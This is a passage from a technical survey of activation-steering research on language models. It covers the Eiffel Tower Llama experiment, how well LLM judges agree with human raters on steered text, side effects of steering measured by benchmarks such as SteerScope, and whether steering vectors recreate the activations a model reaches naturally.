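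The upper limit may also change, because addition applies the full strength on top of any activity that text about the tower already causes. If a prompt brings up the tower early, the model would then reach its breaking point at a lower strength.

Users of the public demo saw the same unevenness. The AI Weirdness blog post *Get working on your April Fools Eiffel Tower* reports that the model fixated on the Eiffel Tower most strongly when given open-ended requests, such as for pickup lines. Some other replies were normal and some were garbled. When asked about the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began with a tidy list of facts, wrongly claimed that the bridge's towers are taller than the Eiffel Tower, and then drifted into an unpunctuated stream of words about sunrise views and love.

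Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested Anthropic's claims on Llama 3.1 8B with open SAEs and found the same kind of fragility. They reproduced basic steering, but the results were sensitive to layer, steering strength and context.

One remedy is to vary the steering strength with the input. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the strength across layers and inputs, so that the edit is strong only where needed. The method was designed for problems like toxicity, where most inputs need no correction. A model that should mention the tower in every answer would need some other signal to set the strength, such as how much the answer already discusses the tower.

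### Twice the natural maximum, not ten times

A strength of 8.5 is 1.8 times the feature's highest natural activity. Templeton and colleagues clamped features to 5 or 10 times the maximum in most of their examples, which would be about 24 or 48 for this feature. Louapre found that strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and could not explain how Anthropic had used such high strengths without breaking the model.

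Part of the answer may be that a multiple of the maximum doesn't measure how large an edit is relative to the activation. In Llama the maximum is 4.77 and the norm is about 15, so ten times the maximum is more than three times the norm. If the bridge feature's maximum in Claude were 5% of the norm, ten times the maximum would be half the norm, the same relative size that worked in Llama. This is hard to check outside Anthropic because Templeton and colleagues rescaled Claude's activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions in the residual stream, which Anthropic keeps secret.

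The larger model may also tolerate more disturbance, but Durmus and colleagues saw Claude's exam scores fall sharply beyond a steering factor of 5. The comparison covers only the examples in the paper, since the steering strength used in the public demo is unknown.

### The test on 400 new prompts

Louapre had randomly split Alpaca-Eval's roughly 800 instructions in half, one half for tuning and one for the final test. He steered the model at a strength of 8.5 on the 400 test instructions and let it generate up to 512 tokens.

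| Measure | Tuning: 50 prompts, 256 tokens | Test: 400 prompts, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | about 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Instruction | about 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Fluency | about 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Harmonic mean, averaged over answers | about 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Harmonic mean of the three averages | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The overall score stayed about the same on new prompts, but its component scores changed. Longer answers probably explain the changes, since they give the model more chances to mention the tower and to start repeating itself.

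The gap between the last two rows shows how the model fails. With averages of 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, the harmonic mean would be

3 / (1/1.03 + 1/1.35 + 1/0.78) = 3 / 2.99 = 1.00

if every answer were about equally mediocre. The actual average is less than half of that, because an answer with a 0 on any question scores 0 overall. An answer without a 0 scores at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at most 44% of the answers avoided a 0. At least 56% missed the tower, ignored the instruction or were unreadable. Louapre mentions in his plans for future work that about 20% of prompts get a 0 on some question. That can't refer to this run, since the average would then be at least 0.8, and probably describes a later, improved version.

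Louapre's prompting baseline told the unsteered model to include a clearly recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response. This baseline scored 1.67 overall and 1.55 for fluency, and beat steering on every measure. With 400 answers per method, a difference of about 14% of a standard deviation is statistically significant, and the gap between prompting and steering is far larger. However, Louapre found the prompted answers somewhat mechanical, as if the reference were there only to satisfy the instruction.

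### Cheap measures of the same qualities

The judge is costly to run, and its grades are so coarse that their harmonic mean can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Louapre therefore also computed three automatic measures.

Surprise is the unsteered model's cross-entropy loss on the steered answer. A value of 1.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of 30%. Some surprise is desirable, because the unsteered model should find it improbable that an answer to a tax question mentions the Eiffel Tower, but too much suggests gibberish.

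Repetition is the share of three-word sequences that repeat earlier ones. "The tower is tall and the tower is old" contains seven three-word sequences, and one of them, "the tower is", occurs for the second time, so its repetition is 1/7, or about 0.14. Louapre found that short answers with values above 0.2 tended to be visibly repetitive. The average in the 400-prompt test was 0.27.

The third measure simply records whether the word "Eiffel" occurs.

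| Correlation with the judge's grade for | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.57 | −0.45 | −0.67 |
| Repetition | 0.00 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| "Eiffel" in the text | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

A measure of repetition could almost replace the judge for two of the three grades. But the correlations were calculated over the whole sweep, from unsteered answers to complete breakdown, and any sensible measure would separate those extremes. The correlations may be weaker among answers at a single steering strength, where researchers most need to tell good answers from bad.

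Concept grades are low at both ends of the sweep and high in the middle, while repetition keeps rising. A correlation coefficient can't detect a relation of that shape, so the zero correlation between repetition and concept doesn't mean that the two are unrelated.

The word test agrees only moderately with the judge. The model sometimes misspelled "Eiffel", which the judge accepted and the word test did not. But the judge sometimes did not count indirect references, such as mentions of Paris or a large metal structure.

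### Clamping at the same strength

Louapre then tried to improve the result, starting with clamping. At the same strength of 8.5, clamping made the tower appear more often by both the judge's grade and the word test, with no loss of fluency or relevance. He shows the gain in a bar chart without stating its size. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite on Gemma models, and he suggests that the model or the concept may explain the difference.

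The kind of clamping may matter too. The demo's code on Hugging Face doesn't run the SAE's encoder. It takes the activation's component along the direction, removes it, and adds the fixed strength:

x → x + (c − v · x)·v

With c = 8.5, a token whose component is 3 gets an addition of 5.5, and one whose component is −2 gets 10.5. Anthropic's clamping would add the full 8.5 wherever the feature is inactive, whatever the component. If the experiment used the same code as the demo, its result is little evidence about Anthropic's version of the edit. The two edits also differ in effective strength. If the component averages −2 over ordinary tokens, clamping to 8.5 is on average as strong as adding 10.5. A sweep over strengths for both edits, like the curves Conmy and Nanda drew, would separate the effect of the method from the effect of its strength.

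Louapre also suggests that the model may have "suppressor" features that counteract an unusually strong concept, and that clamping overrides them. In the demo's code, clamping would cancel any suppression that has reached layer 15 as a negative component along the direction, but it could not affect suppression in later layers.

He had noticed that the model sometimes says it is the Eiffel Tower and then takes it back. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models openly correct themselves in this way when steered towards off-topic concepts. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 3.8% of cases, and smaller Llama and Gemma models did so less often. Explicit retractions are therefore too rare to explain many of the answers in which the Eiffel Tower Llama doesn't mention the tower, though the model may also suppress the concept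 without an explicit retraction.

### Treating the repetition directly

Since repetition was the main cause of poor fluency, Louapre lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 and added a repetition penalty of 1.1. The penalty lowers the logit of every token the model has already written, so a logit of 22, for instance, falls to 20. Repetition declined and fluency clearly improved, and the model mentioned the tower no less often. He changed both settings together, so the effect of each is unknown.

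Wu and colleagues had decided against such a penalty in AxBench, arguing that it doesn't reflect how people normally use a model. The penalty also doesn't stop the edited activations from pushing the model towards repeating itself; it only keeps some of the repetitions out of the text.

### Eight features instead of one

Even with these changes, the concept grade stayed far below 2. Louapre suspected that a single feature covers only part of the concept, and that raising it alone puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. Raising several Eiffel Tower features together might work better.

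His search had produced 19 features that referred unambiguously to the tower. He dropped six from layer 3, three from layer 7 and two from layer 27, which left eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Each needs its own strength. Trying ten values for each would take 100 million combinations, so he used Bayesian optimisation, which works in a loop:

1. Steer the model with one combination of strengths and score the answer.
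2. Fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. For any untried combination, it gives an expected score and an uncertainty.
3. Try next a combination that looks promising on both counts, and repeat.

He scored each combination on one answer to one prompt, because averaging over many answers would have wasted effort on bad ones. A good score could be luck, so every fifth step he retested the combination that the Gaussian process rated best, which might not be the one with the highest score so far.

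Most poor combinations score exactly 0, which gives the search no hint of where to go. For those answers, Louapre subtracted a small penalty made from the cheap measures:

0.05 · (|surprise − 1.2| + 3 · repetition)

A failed answer with a surprise of 1.5 and a repetition of 0.4 gets −0.075, and one with 1.3 and 0.1 gets −0.02. These scores let the search rank the second as closer to working.

He first optimised two features, from layers 15 and 19, and then all eight. Both versions were only marginally better than a single clamped feature with the repetition penalty. Fluency and relevance rose a little, but the concept grade fell slightly.

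The search may have missed the best combination because of the noise. The features may also be redundant. Louapre noticed that several of the texts that most activate the layer-15 feature also activate the layer-19 feature. A vector added at layer 15 is also still in the residual stream at layer 19, so it may already increase that feature's activation.

The result doesn't rule out gains from a different mix of features. When Templeton and colleagues looked at the word "Bridge" in "Golden Gate Bridge", the active features included ones for bridges in general and for other landmarks. Louapre deliberately excluded features for Paris, towers and famous landmarks, so his eight features were near-synonyms and didn't cover the related concepts that appear with the tower in ordinary text.

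### One concept on one model

The experiment shows by counterexample that steering a chat model into something like Golden Gate Claude doesn't require a model of Claude's size or an SAE with millions of features.

SAE steering scored 0.44 here, compared with 0.165 on AxBench, but this is not clear evidence that it worked better. Prompting also scored higher here, at 1.67 compared with 0.894, so the Eiffel Tower was an easier target, the judge was more generous, or both. As a share of the prompting score, steering reached 26% here and 18% on AxBench. Louapre also considers the two sets of results not directly comparable.

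Prompting also did better than steering in tests of other goals on related models. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared prompting with Auto Steer, a feature-steering tool from the company Goodfire, on ten goals with 30 prompts each, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Steering alone lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and brought out the wanted behaviour less strongly than a plain instruction did.

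The rule of steering at half the activation norm comes from one feature at one layer, so it is a sensible starting point for a sweep but doesn't replace one. Louapre also didn't test a random direction of length 8.5. If adding such a vector left the answers fluent, the damage would be specific to the Eiffel Tower direction, and another feature might cause less. If it ruined them too, the size of the edit would be the problem, and a better feature would have to work at a lower strength.

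## How well judges score steered text, and what steering damages

Louapre's experiment studied one concept in one model and, like AxBench, used a language model to grade the text. In 2026 several groups compared such grades with human grades and measured how steering affects abilities unrelated to the chosen concept. Researchers also tested whether methods that are good at adding a concept are also good at removing one.

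### Adding carrots and removing toxicity

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods on both tasks. They used SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters). Each model came in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which its developers had trained further to answer requests. The steering methods were:

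- Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference in means, taken at the last token of each text, to every new token.
- Inference-time intervention (ITI), which trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart and takes its direction from the classifier.
- Linear AcT, which fits a map x → a·x + b for each number in the activation, so that activations without the concept become distributed like those with it.

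The 60 concepts to add were ten categories, such as vegetables, and five members of each, such as carrots. They are much plainer than AxBench's labels. Another model wrote 400 training sentences per concept. For each combination of concept, method and model, Macocco and colleagues generated 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens from short requests like "Tell a myth". To test removal, they gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic text and checked whether the continuation was harmless. The judge, OLMo2-32B, used AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, but they reported each grade separately so that a gain in one could not hide a loss in another.

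In the base models, steering that brought out the concept strongly also made the text much less fluent and less relevant to the request. Much of the damage was repetition, as when SmolLM3, steered with Linear AcT, kept writing "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". CAA offered the best compromise of the three steering methods, but prompting and fine-tuning both did better on concept and fluency. For example, when asked for a myth, the smallest Qwen model, fine-tuned on carrots, began a story about a lone carrot thriving on a dark night. Steering also became less effective as the models got larger, whereas prompting improved.

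### Do instruction-tuned models resist steering?

Steering barely worked in the instruction-tuned models. Their concept scores were only slightly above those of the unedited models, and most of the texts looked the same as unsteered ones. The texts stayed fluent and relevant because the edit changed so little. Toxicity did fall at least mildly in most cases. Macocco and colleagues consider these results important because the chatbots that people want to control are instruction-tuned.

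However, they ran each method at only one setting per model, so the edit may have been too weak. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, also used the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, but chose the strength separately for each concept. On AxBench concepts, CAA raised the overall score from 0.15 to 0.41, and Linear AcT raised it to 0.58. Their CAA edited the residual stream at one layer, while Macocco and colleagues edited the attention outputs at every layer. The models in AxBench and the Eiffel Tower experiment were also instruction-tuned. Instruction-tuned models therefore seem steerable, but a setting that works on a base model may not work on its instruction-tuned version.

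### Why removal may be different

The ranking reversed when the task was to remove toxicity. Prompting and fine-tuning did worse than all three steering methods, often by a wide margin. Macocco and colleagues therefore apply AxBench's conclusion about prompting only to adding concepts. Steering may do better at removing toxicity because an instruction to be polite has to compete with a prompt written to provoke toxicity, while a steering edit pushes in the same direction whatever the prompt contains.

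The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing a concept, though, because toxicity is a manner of writing and carrots are a subject. Removing carrots from answers to questions about carrots would be a cleaner test. The judge also had instructions to ignore coherence when scoring toxicity, so a meaningless continuation could count as a full success. The fluency grades in the main comparison come from the task of adding concepts, so they don't show how often this happened. Macocco and colleagues add that they tried only simple prompts and that more elaborate ones might remove toxicity better.

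### Text statistics in place of a judge

Macocco and colleagues also looked for measures that take less compute than the judge. They compared each one with the judge's grades using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Cheap measure | Judge's grade | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the text and the concept's name, from a sentence-embedding model | Concept | 0.97 |
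| Share of texts that a small classifier labels non-toxic | Absence of toxicity | 0.96 |
| Similarity between the text and the request | Instruction | 0.83 |
| Type-token ratio | Fluency | 0.81 |
| Perplexity under another language model | Fluency | 0 |

The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, for a ratio of 0.6. Writing the sentence twice lowers the ratio to 0.3.

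Perplexity is the surprising failure, since steering papers commonly use it to check fluency. Three of the published examples show what goes wrong:

| Text | Perplexity | Similarity to "carrot" |
|---|---|---|
| Two plain sentences on the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.542 |
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 | 0.600 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.699 |

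The loop is easy to predict, so it has the lowest perplexity, while the odd but grammatical question has the highest. Conmy and Nanda had avoided this problem by measuring the steered model's loss on existing text instead of its own output. Louapre did find a correlation of −0.67 between fluency and a similar measure, but he varied the strength of a single edit, whereas Macocco and colleagues compared different methods, including fine-tuning, which produced fluent but unusual text.

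The high correlations apply to 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method, including the unedited models. They are weaker evidence about single texts. Texts with a concept grade of 1 had an average similarity of 0.20 (standard deviation 0.13), and those with a grade of 2 averaged 0.39 (standard deviation 0.15), so the two groups overlap considerably. The measure also gave the carrot loop a higher score than the sensible sentences. Macocco and colleagues warn that the type-token ratio may stop working once better methods cause subtler damage than repetition.

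### How closely judges agree with people

To check the judge, Macocco and colleagues graded 1,200 of the texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. They graded another 200 for toxicity. The table shows how far their grades were from the judge's.

| Grade | Same | 1 apart | 2 apart | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.620 |
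| Instruction | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.456 |
| Absence of toxicity | 172 | 28 | 0 | 0.856 |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = 1 − (average distance between the grades) / (average distance expected by chance)

The judge was closer to the human grades on fluency than on concept, with an average distance of 0.17 compared with 0.21. Fluency still has a lower kappa because kappa measures agreement relative to chance, and fluency grades varied less. A judge that assigned grades at random in the same proportions would have been about 0.44 away on average for fluency and 0.96 for concept.

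The human raters' average kappa with one another was 0.82 on the 30 texts they all graded. More than half of the one-point differences between the judge and the raters on the instruction question arose when a model was asked to "Explain a belief" and defined the word "belief". The judge graded this 2, and the raters graded it 1. Macocco and colleagues also found that the judge agreed better with people when it gave the grade before the explanation, whereas in AxBench the explanation comes first.

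Xenos and colleagues ran a study with 23 raters and harder concepts. They chose ten AxBench labels, such as "references to islands and geographical locations", and six instructions for each. They generated answers with the unsteered model and four steering methods: CAA, Linear AcT, a vector along the main direction of variation in the concept's activations, and their own method. Theirs takes a difference in means and removes the parts along directions in which other concepts vary more. After four technical failures, 296 answers remained.

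Human raters and the judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, graded the same text with nearly the same information. Raters first saw the answer alone and graded its fluency, then saw the instruction and graded relevance, and finally saw the concept and graded the answer on it, with no way to go back. The judge graded each of these in a separate request, and the request for the concept grade didn't include the instruction, which raters had already read. Raters didn't know which method produced an answer and never saw two answers to the same instruction. They also had to pass two test items, one of which required giving a 0 for fluency to a sentence repeated three times.

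The human grades ranked the five methods in the same order as the judge's. The new method scored 1.01 overall with both. Agreement on single answers was much weaker:

| Grade | Correlation between people and judge | Exact agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.548 | 54.8% |
| Instruction | 0.548 | 67.4% |
| Fluency | 0.194 | 71.1% |

Raters gave 228 answers the top fluency grade of 2, while the judge gave 175 answers a 1, so at least 107 answers must have received a 2 from raters and a 1 from the judge. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the judge's stricter standard and to the many top grades, which leave little variation to correlate. The instructions may also have contributed, because only the raters were told to ignore lists, headings and other formatting.

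People also disagreed with one another about the concept in nearly half of the cases, so there was no firm standard to check the judge against. The concept is probably harder to grade for a vague label than for a specific one such as carrots. A judge that is unreliable on single answers can still rank methods correctly if its errors average out over the roughly 60 answers per method. Averaging doesn't remove an error that favours one method, such as the bias towards proper nouns that Chalnev and colleagues suspected in GPT-4o mini.

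Coarser categories are easier to validate. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to label each answer as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. A human annotator independently labelled 102 of the answers, and the model's labels matched the annotator's in 94% of cases.

| Label | Items | Precision | Recall |
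|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Target concept | 26 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Corrupted | 51 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Precision is the share of the judge's labels that the annotator confirmed, and recall is the share of the annotator's labels that the judge found. The judge was least reliable when it labeled an answer normal, the label for a failed steering attempt. Half of the sampled answers were corrupted, the easiest category to label, so accuracy could be lower on a set with fewer of them. The study had only one annotator, so it did not measure how often two people would agree.

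### A broken answer can still express the behaviour

Gao's three labels force the judge to choose between "target concept" and "corrupted". A judge that grades only the behaviour can give a broken answer a high score. In one example from *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction from humans. They asked the model whether it would agree to a change that made it write in the style of a particular book.

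| Steering factor | Answer | Behaviour (−5 to 5) | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Agrees and asks about the book | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | Agrees, then repeats "What's gonna make it even better?" | 3 | 0 |

The grade of 3 has some basis, since the second answer opens by accepting the change. But an average of such grades would make the higher factor look moderately successful when the model had stopped producing usable text. The problem is worse for a behaviour like hallucination, because a judge can mistake nonsense for invented facts.

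Hundia and colleagues therefore grade fluency separately. They accept a steering factor at a given layer only if more than 28 of 32 answers score at least 1 for fluency, and only then compare behaviour scores. AxBench instead uses a harmonic mean, which gives a broken answer an overall score of 0. This also works when only some of the answers at a given strength are broken.

A fluency filter doesn't catch errors in the behaviour grade. In another example, the unsteered model is offered a small reward now or a larger one later and replies that it is not capable of wanting rewards. The judge gave this −5, the grade for a clear focus on the long term, although the scale reserves 0 for answers without a stance. Steering moved the score to 5, so the example shows a change of 10 points when 5 would be more accurate.

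### A blinded control

The Eiffel Tower experiment and the single-neuron demonstrations had no random-direction control, which is needed even with a perfect judge. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its scoring. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can find the best SAE feature for a concept, and part of an agent's score depends on how well its feature steers Gemma-2-9B.

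1. For each prompt, the model writes three answers: one unsteered, one with the feature's direction added, and one with a random direction of the same length added.
2. GPT-4o receives the three answers together without labels that identify them. It rates each from 0 to 4 for the concept and for how well it preserves the instruction, and flags degenerate text separately.
3. The judge repeats the rating in a second pass, and the researchers average the concept ratings for each condition.

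If T is the average concept rating, the steering score is

100 · (T_steered − the larger of T_unsteered and T_random) / 4

with negative values set to 0. For example, ratings of 2.6 for steered, 0.2 for unsteered and 0.6 for random text give 100 · (2.6 − 0.6) / 4 = 50. Subtracting the larger control rating allows both for chance mentions and for the effect of an arbitrary disturbance.

Removing the labels keeps the judge from rating an answer higher just because the judge knows it is supposed to contain the concept. The blinding can't be perfect, since strongly steered text often looks strange, but steering in a random direction reduces this problem by providing a second disturbed answer.

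Across 20 tasks, features chosen by experts scored 57.75, a gain of about 2.3 points on the four-point scale. The best AI agent's features scored 31.47. The agents came much closer on a test of whether the feature responds only to the right texts, where the highest agent score was 92.91 and the experts scored 98.92.

The score doesn't include damage, which is rated separately, so readers need to consider both. For real estate, one agent chose a broader feature that brought out the concept more strongly, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 32.5% to 52.5%.

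### Damage to other abilities

Fluency and relevance are only two of the things steering can harm. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on AxBench concepts with the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Their suite, SteerScope, has 11 measures of side effects:

| Area | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Language | Fluency |
| Abilities | Relevance to the instruction, compliance with exact instructions, language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics |
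| Safety and reliability | Success of jailbreaks, refusal of harmless requests, truthfulness, and social bias in ambiguous and unambiguous questions |

The composite is the plain average of 11 losses, one for each measure. Each loss is the unsteered model's score minus the steered model's, divided by the range of the scale. A drop in fluency from 1.8 to 1.4 on the 0-to-2 scale counts as 0.2, and a drop in knowledge from 60% to 55% counts as 0.05. For measures where a higher value is worse, such as jailbreak success, the sign is reversed.

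No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without a larger composite loss on either model. This includes Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer PSR edit, which had beaten prompting on AxBench. PSR raised the concept grade by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite losses of 0.11 and 0.12. The composite gives equal weight to a loss in mathematics and a rise in jailbreaks, which may not suit every use.

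The next table shows the losses in relevance and fluency on the 2B model, for 50 concepts and English prompts. Each method ran at the strength with the best overall score. The last column gives the sum of the two losses divided by the gain in concept score.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
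| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.31 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 | 0.38 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.42 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 | 0.77 |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 | 0.77 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.377 | 1.24 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.706 | 0.541 | 0.348 | 1.26 |
| Difference in means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 1.67 |

FLAS uses a network to compute the edit from a description of the concept, and the supervised steering vector is a single vector trained to make example answers probable. The single-layer PSR edit did the most total damage, at 0.97 points, while difference in means did the most damage relative to what it achieved. The table includes only methods that raised the overall score by at least 0.1, which excludes SAE features, so it doesn't show how much damage they do.

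Losses in relevance and fluency explain only part of the composite for the all-layer PSR edit. These two losses, each divided by the measure's range of 2, add up to 0.28, while a composite of 0.11 implies a total of 1.21 over all 11 measures. If the 50 concepts are typical, the other nine measures therefore lost about a tenth of their range on average, which AxBench would not have detected.

Some weak edits improved results on unrelated measures, and steering in the opposite direction removed the improvement or made the results worse. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the steering directions overlap with other concepts, since a general disturbance would have had a similar effect either way.

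Steering tended to do more damage when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish than when they were in English. The concept usually appeared about as strongly, but relevance fell further for 11 of 13 methods and fluency fell further for 9. With difference in means, both losses were more than twice as large as in English.

Long conversations can make the damage from steering worse. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 20 turns on five concepts, keeping the edited activations from earlier turns in memory. With CAA, the share of replies that scored at least 1 for fluency fell from 65% in the first turns to 13% in the last, as the model got stuck in loops. With their own method, it fell from 98% to 83%. Prompting kept every reply fluent, but the share that expressed the concept dropped from 91% to 71%. In the last turns, 80% of replies steered with the new method were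 both fluent and on the concept, compared with 71% for prompting.

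## Does a steering vector do what a copied activation does?

Judges and word counts measure what a steered model writes, so they can't show whether steering puts the model into the state it would reach by itself on a suitable prompt or produces the same words through a different internal state. A copied activation is a good comparison because the model reached that state by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares function-vector steering with activation copying on simple word tasks.

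### Building a function vector

To condense worked examples of English-to-Spanish translation into a function vector, Shih and colleagues took five steps.

1. Write correct prompts, each with ten worked examples, such as "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", followed by a new English word.
2. Write shuffled prompts with the same words but the wrong pairings, so that "dog" goes with "gato". These examples no longer demonstrate translation.
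3. Record each head's average output at the last token of the correct prompts.
4. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, patch one head with its average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. The mean rise is the head's average indirect effect.
5. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

The vector comes from patching experiments, but the final edit adds it to the model's activations. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the method, used the top ten attention heads in GPT-J. Shih and colleagues used three heads in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Llama-3.1-8B, then multiplied the vectors by 15 and 10, respectively.

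### Patches and vectors on the same prompts

For each model, they picked one task, layer and strength at which steering worked well. They used past-tense formation at layer 7 in Qwen and Spanish translation at layer 8 in Llama. They then edited the activation at the last token of 64 new shuffled prompts per model. A one-layer patch replaces this activation with the one from the matching correct prompt at the chosen layer, and an all-layer patch does so at every later layer too.

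The score uses the margin M, the log probability of the right answer minus that of another word from the same set of answers:

effect = (average change in M under the edit) / (average change in M under the all-layer patch)

The all-layer patch raised the margin by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the alternative by about 82 and 14, respectively. Both models then preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. This is unsurprising, since the patch also replaces the last layer's output, from which the model predicts the next token. Other edits are measured against this patch and can in principle score above 1.

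In the table, the "natural change" is the difference between the correct and shuffled activations at the chosen layer. The last four rows show other directions scaled to the length of the steering vector.

| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| All-layer patch | 1 | 1 |
| One-layer patch | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
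| Natural change, stretched | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, stretched | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Steering vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Copying the state that correct examples produce at that layer had almost no effect. Applying the steering vector at the size of the natural change also had almost no effect. Both edits should have worked if the vector worked by recreating that state. The successful vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. A vector can therefore change the answer without recreating the activation the model would naturally have at that point.

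The vector's direction mattered a great deal in Llama, where only the vector for the task clearly favoured the right answer and a random vector of the same length favoured the wrong one. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task did at least as well as the intended one, so the intended vector's success there is weak evidence of what it represents. Shih and colleagues warn against reading this as a general difference between the two model families, because the task, layer and strength also differed.

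The Qwen column also shows the effect of size alone. Patching one layer replaces the activation x with the copied activation s, which is the same as adding the difference s − x. Stretching that difference to the length of the steering vector, without changing its direction, raised the effect from 0.014 to 0.612. Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum may exaggerate its influence in the same way.

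### Why one layer was not enough

The failure of the one-layer patch supports only a narrow conclusion, because the patch changes only the last token and the earlier tokens still hold the shuffled examples. Shih and colleagues also chose the layer because steering worked there, and all the heads that supply the two vectors are in later layers. The last token of a correct prompt may therefore contain little about the task at that layer, whereas steering adds information there that the model normally computes in later layers.

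*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a larger study of word tasks, supports this reading. Patching the residual stream at particular layers fully restored the tasks that vectors steered well, so a single layer can be enough if it is the right one. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the answer became readable with the logit lens only around layers 28 to 32. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate activation to see which tokens it makes most likely.

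Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model quickly turns the added vector into its own task state. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving intact everything the layers in between had computed. In all 14 cases, this removed the task-specific effect unless they subtracted the vector at layer 22 or later in Qwen, or layer 18 or later in Llama. The effect therefore depended on the vector remaining present through most of the network.

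In another test, they gave the right answer one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. Swapping the labels did not reverse the steering effect, and part of it stayed with the same literal label. The vector therefore does not simply mean "give the correct answer", whichever label that answer has.

### An edit that the model computes from

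The same paper contains an additive edit that does behave like a change of state. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which the model reads a series of moves and writes the state after each one. The state consists of a tally of the moves and a hidden bit that depends on their order. The rules determine whether the next move flips the bit.

Suppose the model has just written a hidden bit of 1, and an edit changes its internal record to 0 while leaving the written token the same. A model that computes from the edited record should then write 1 if the next move flips the bit and 0 if it doesn't. An edit that only pushed the model towards one fixed answer would not produce both results.

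The researchers made the edit by subtracting one state's average activations from the other's and adding the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. The model's next bit followed from the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits restricted to random subspaces of the same size. When the researchers swapped the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match. The result also held in Mistral-7B, but not in models trained only on final answers. Writing out the intermediate states in training therefore seems to have created the editable record.

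A function vector for the first version of the puzzle produced the intended next bit in 64% of cases, not far below the targeted edit's 80%. However, the two edits had little in common inside the model. The cosine similarity between them was typically 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues don't rule out that later layers might convert the vector into a change of the record, but the vector's success on the output isn't evidence that they do.

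### Copied values can be unnatural too

Copying only part of an activation can produce an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations for some class lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even though each coordinate comes from a natural activation. Copying a single neuron or SAE feature from another run carries the same risk.

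Grant and colleagues found that edits along a mean difference, SAE reconstructions and patches of trained subspaces all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. But if the edit activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, the output may confirm the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason.

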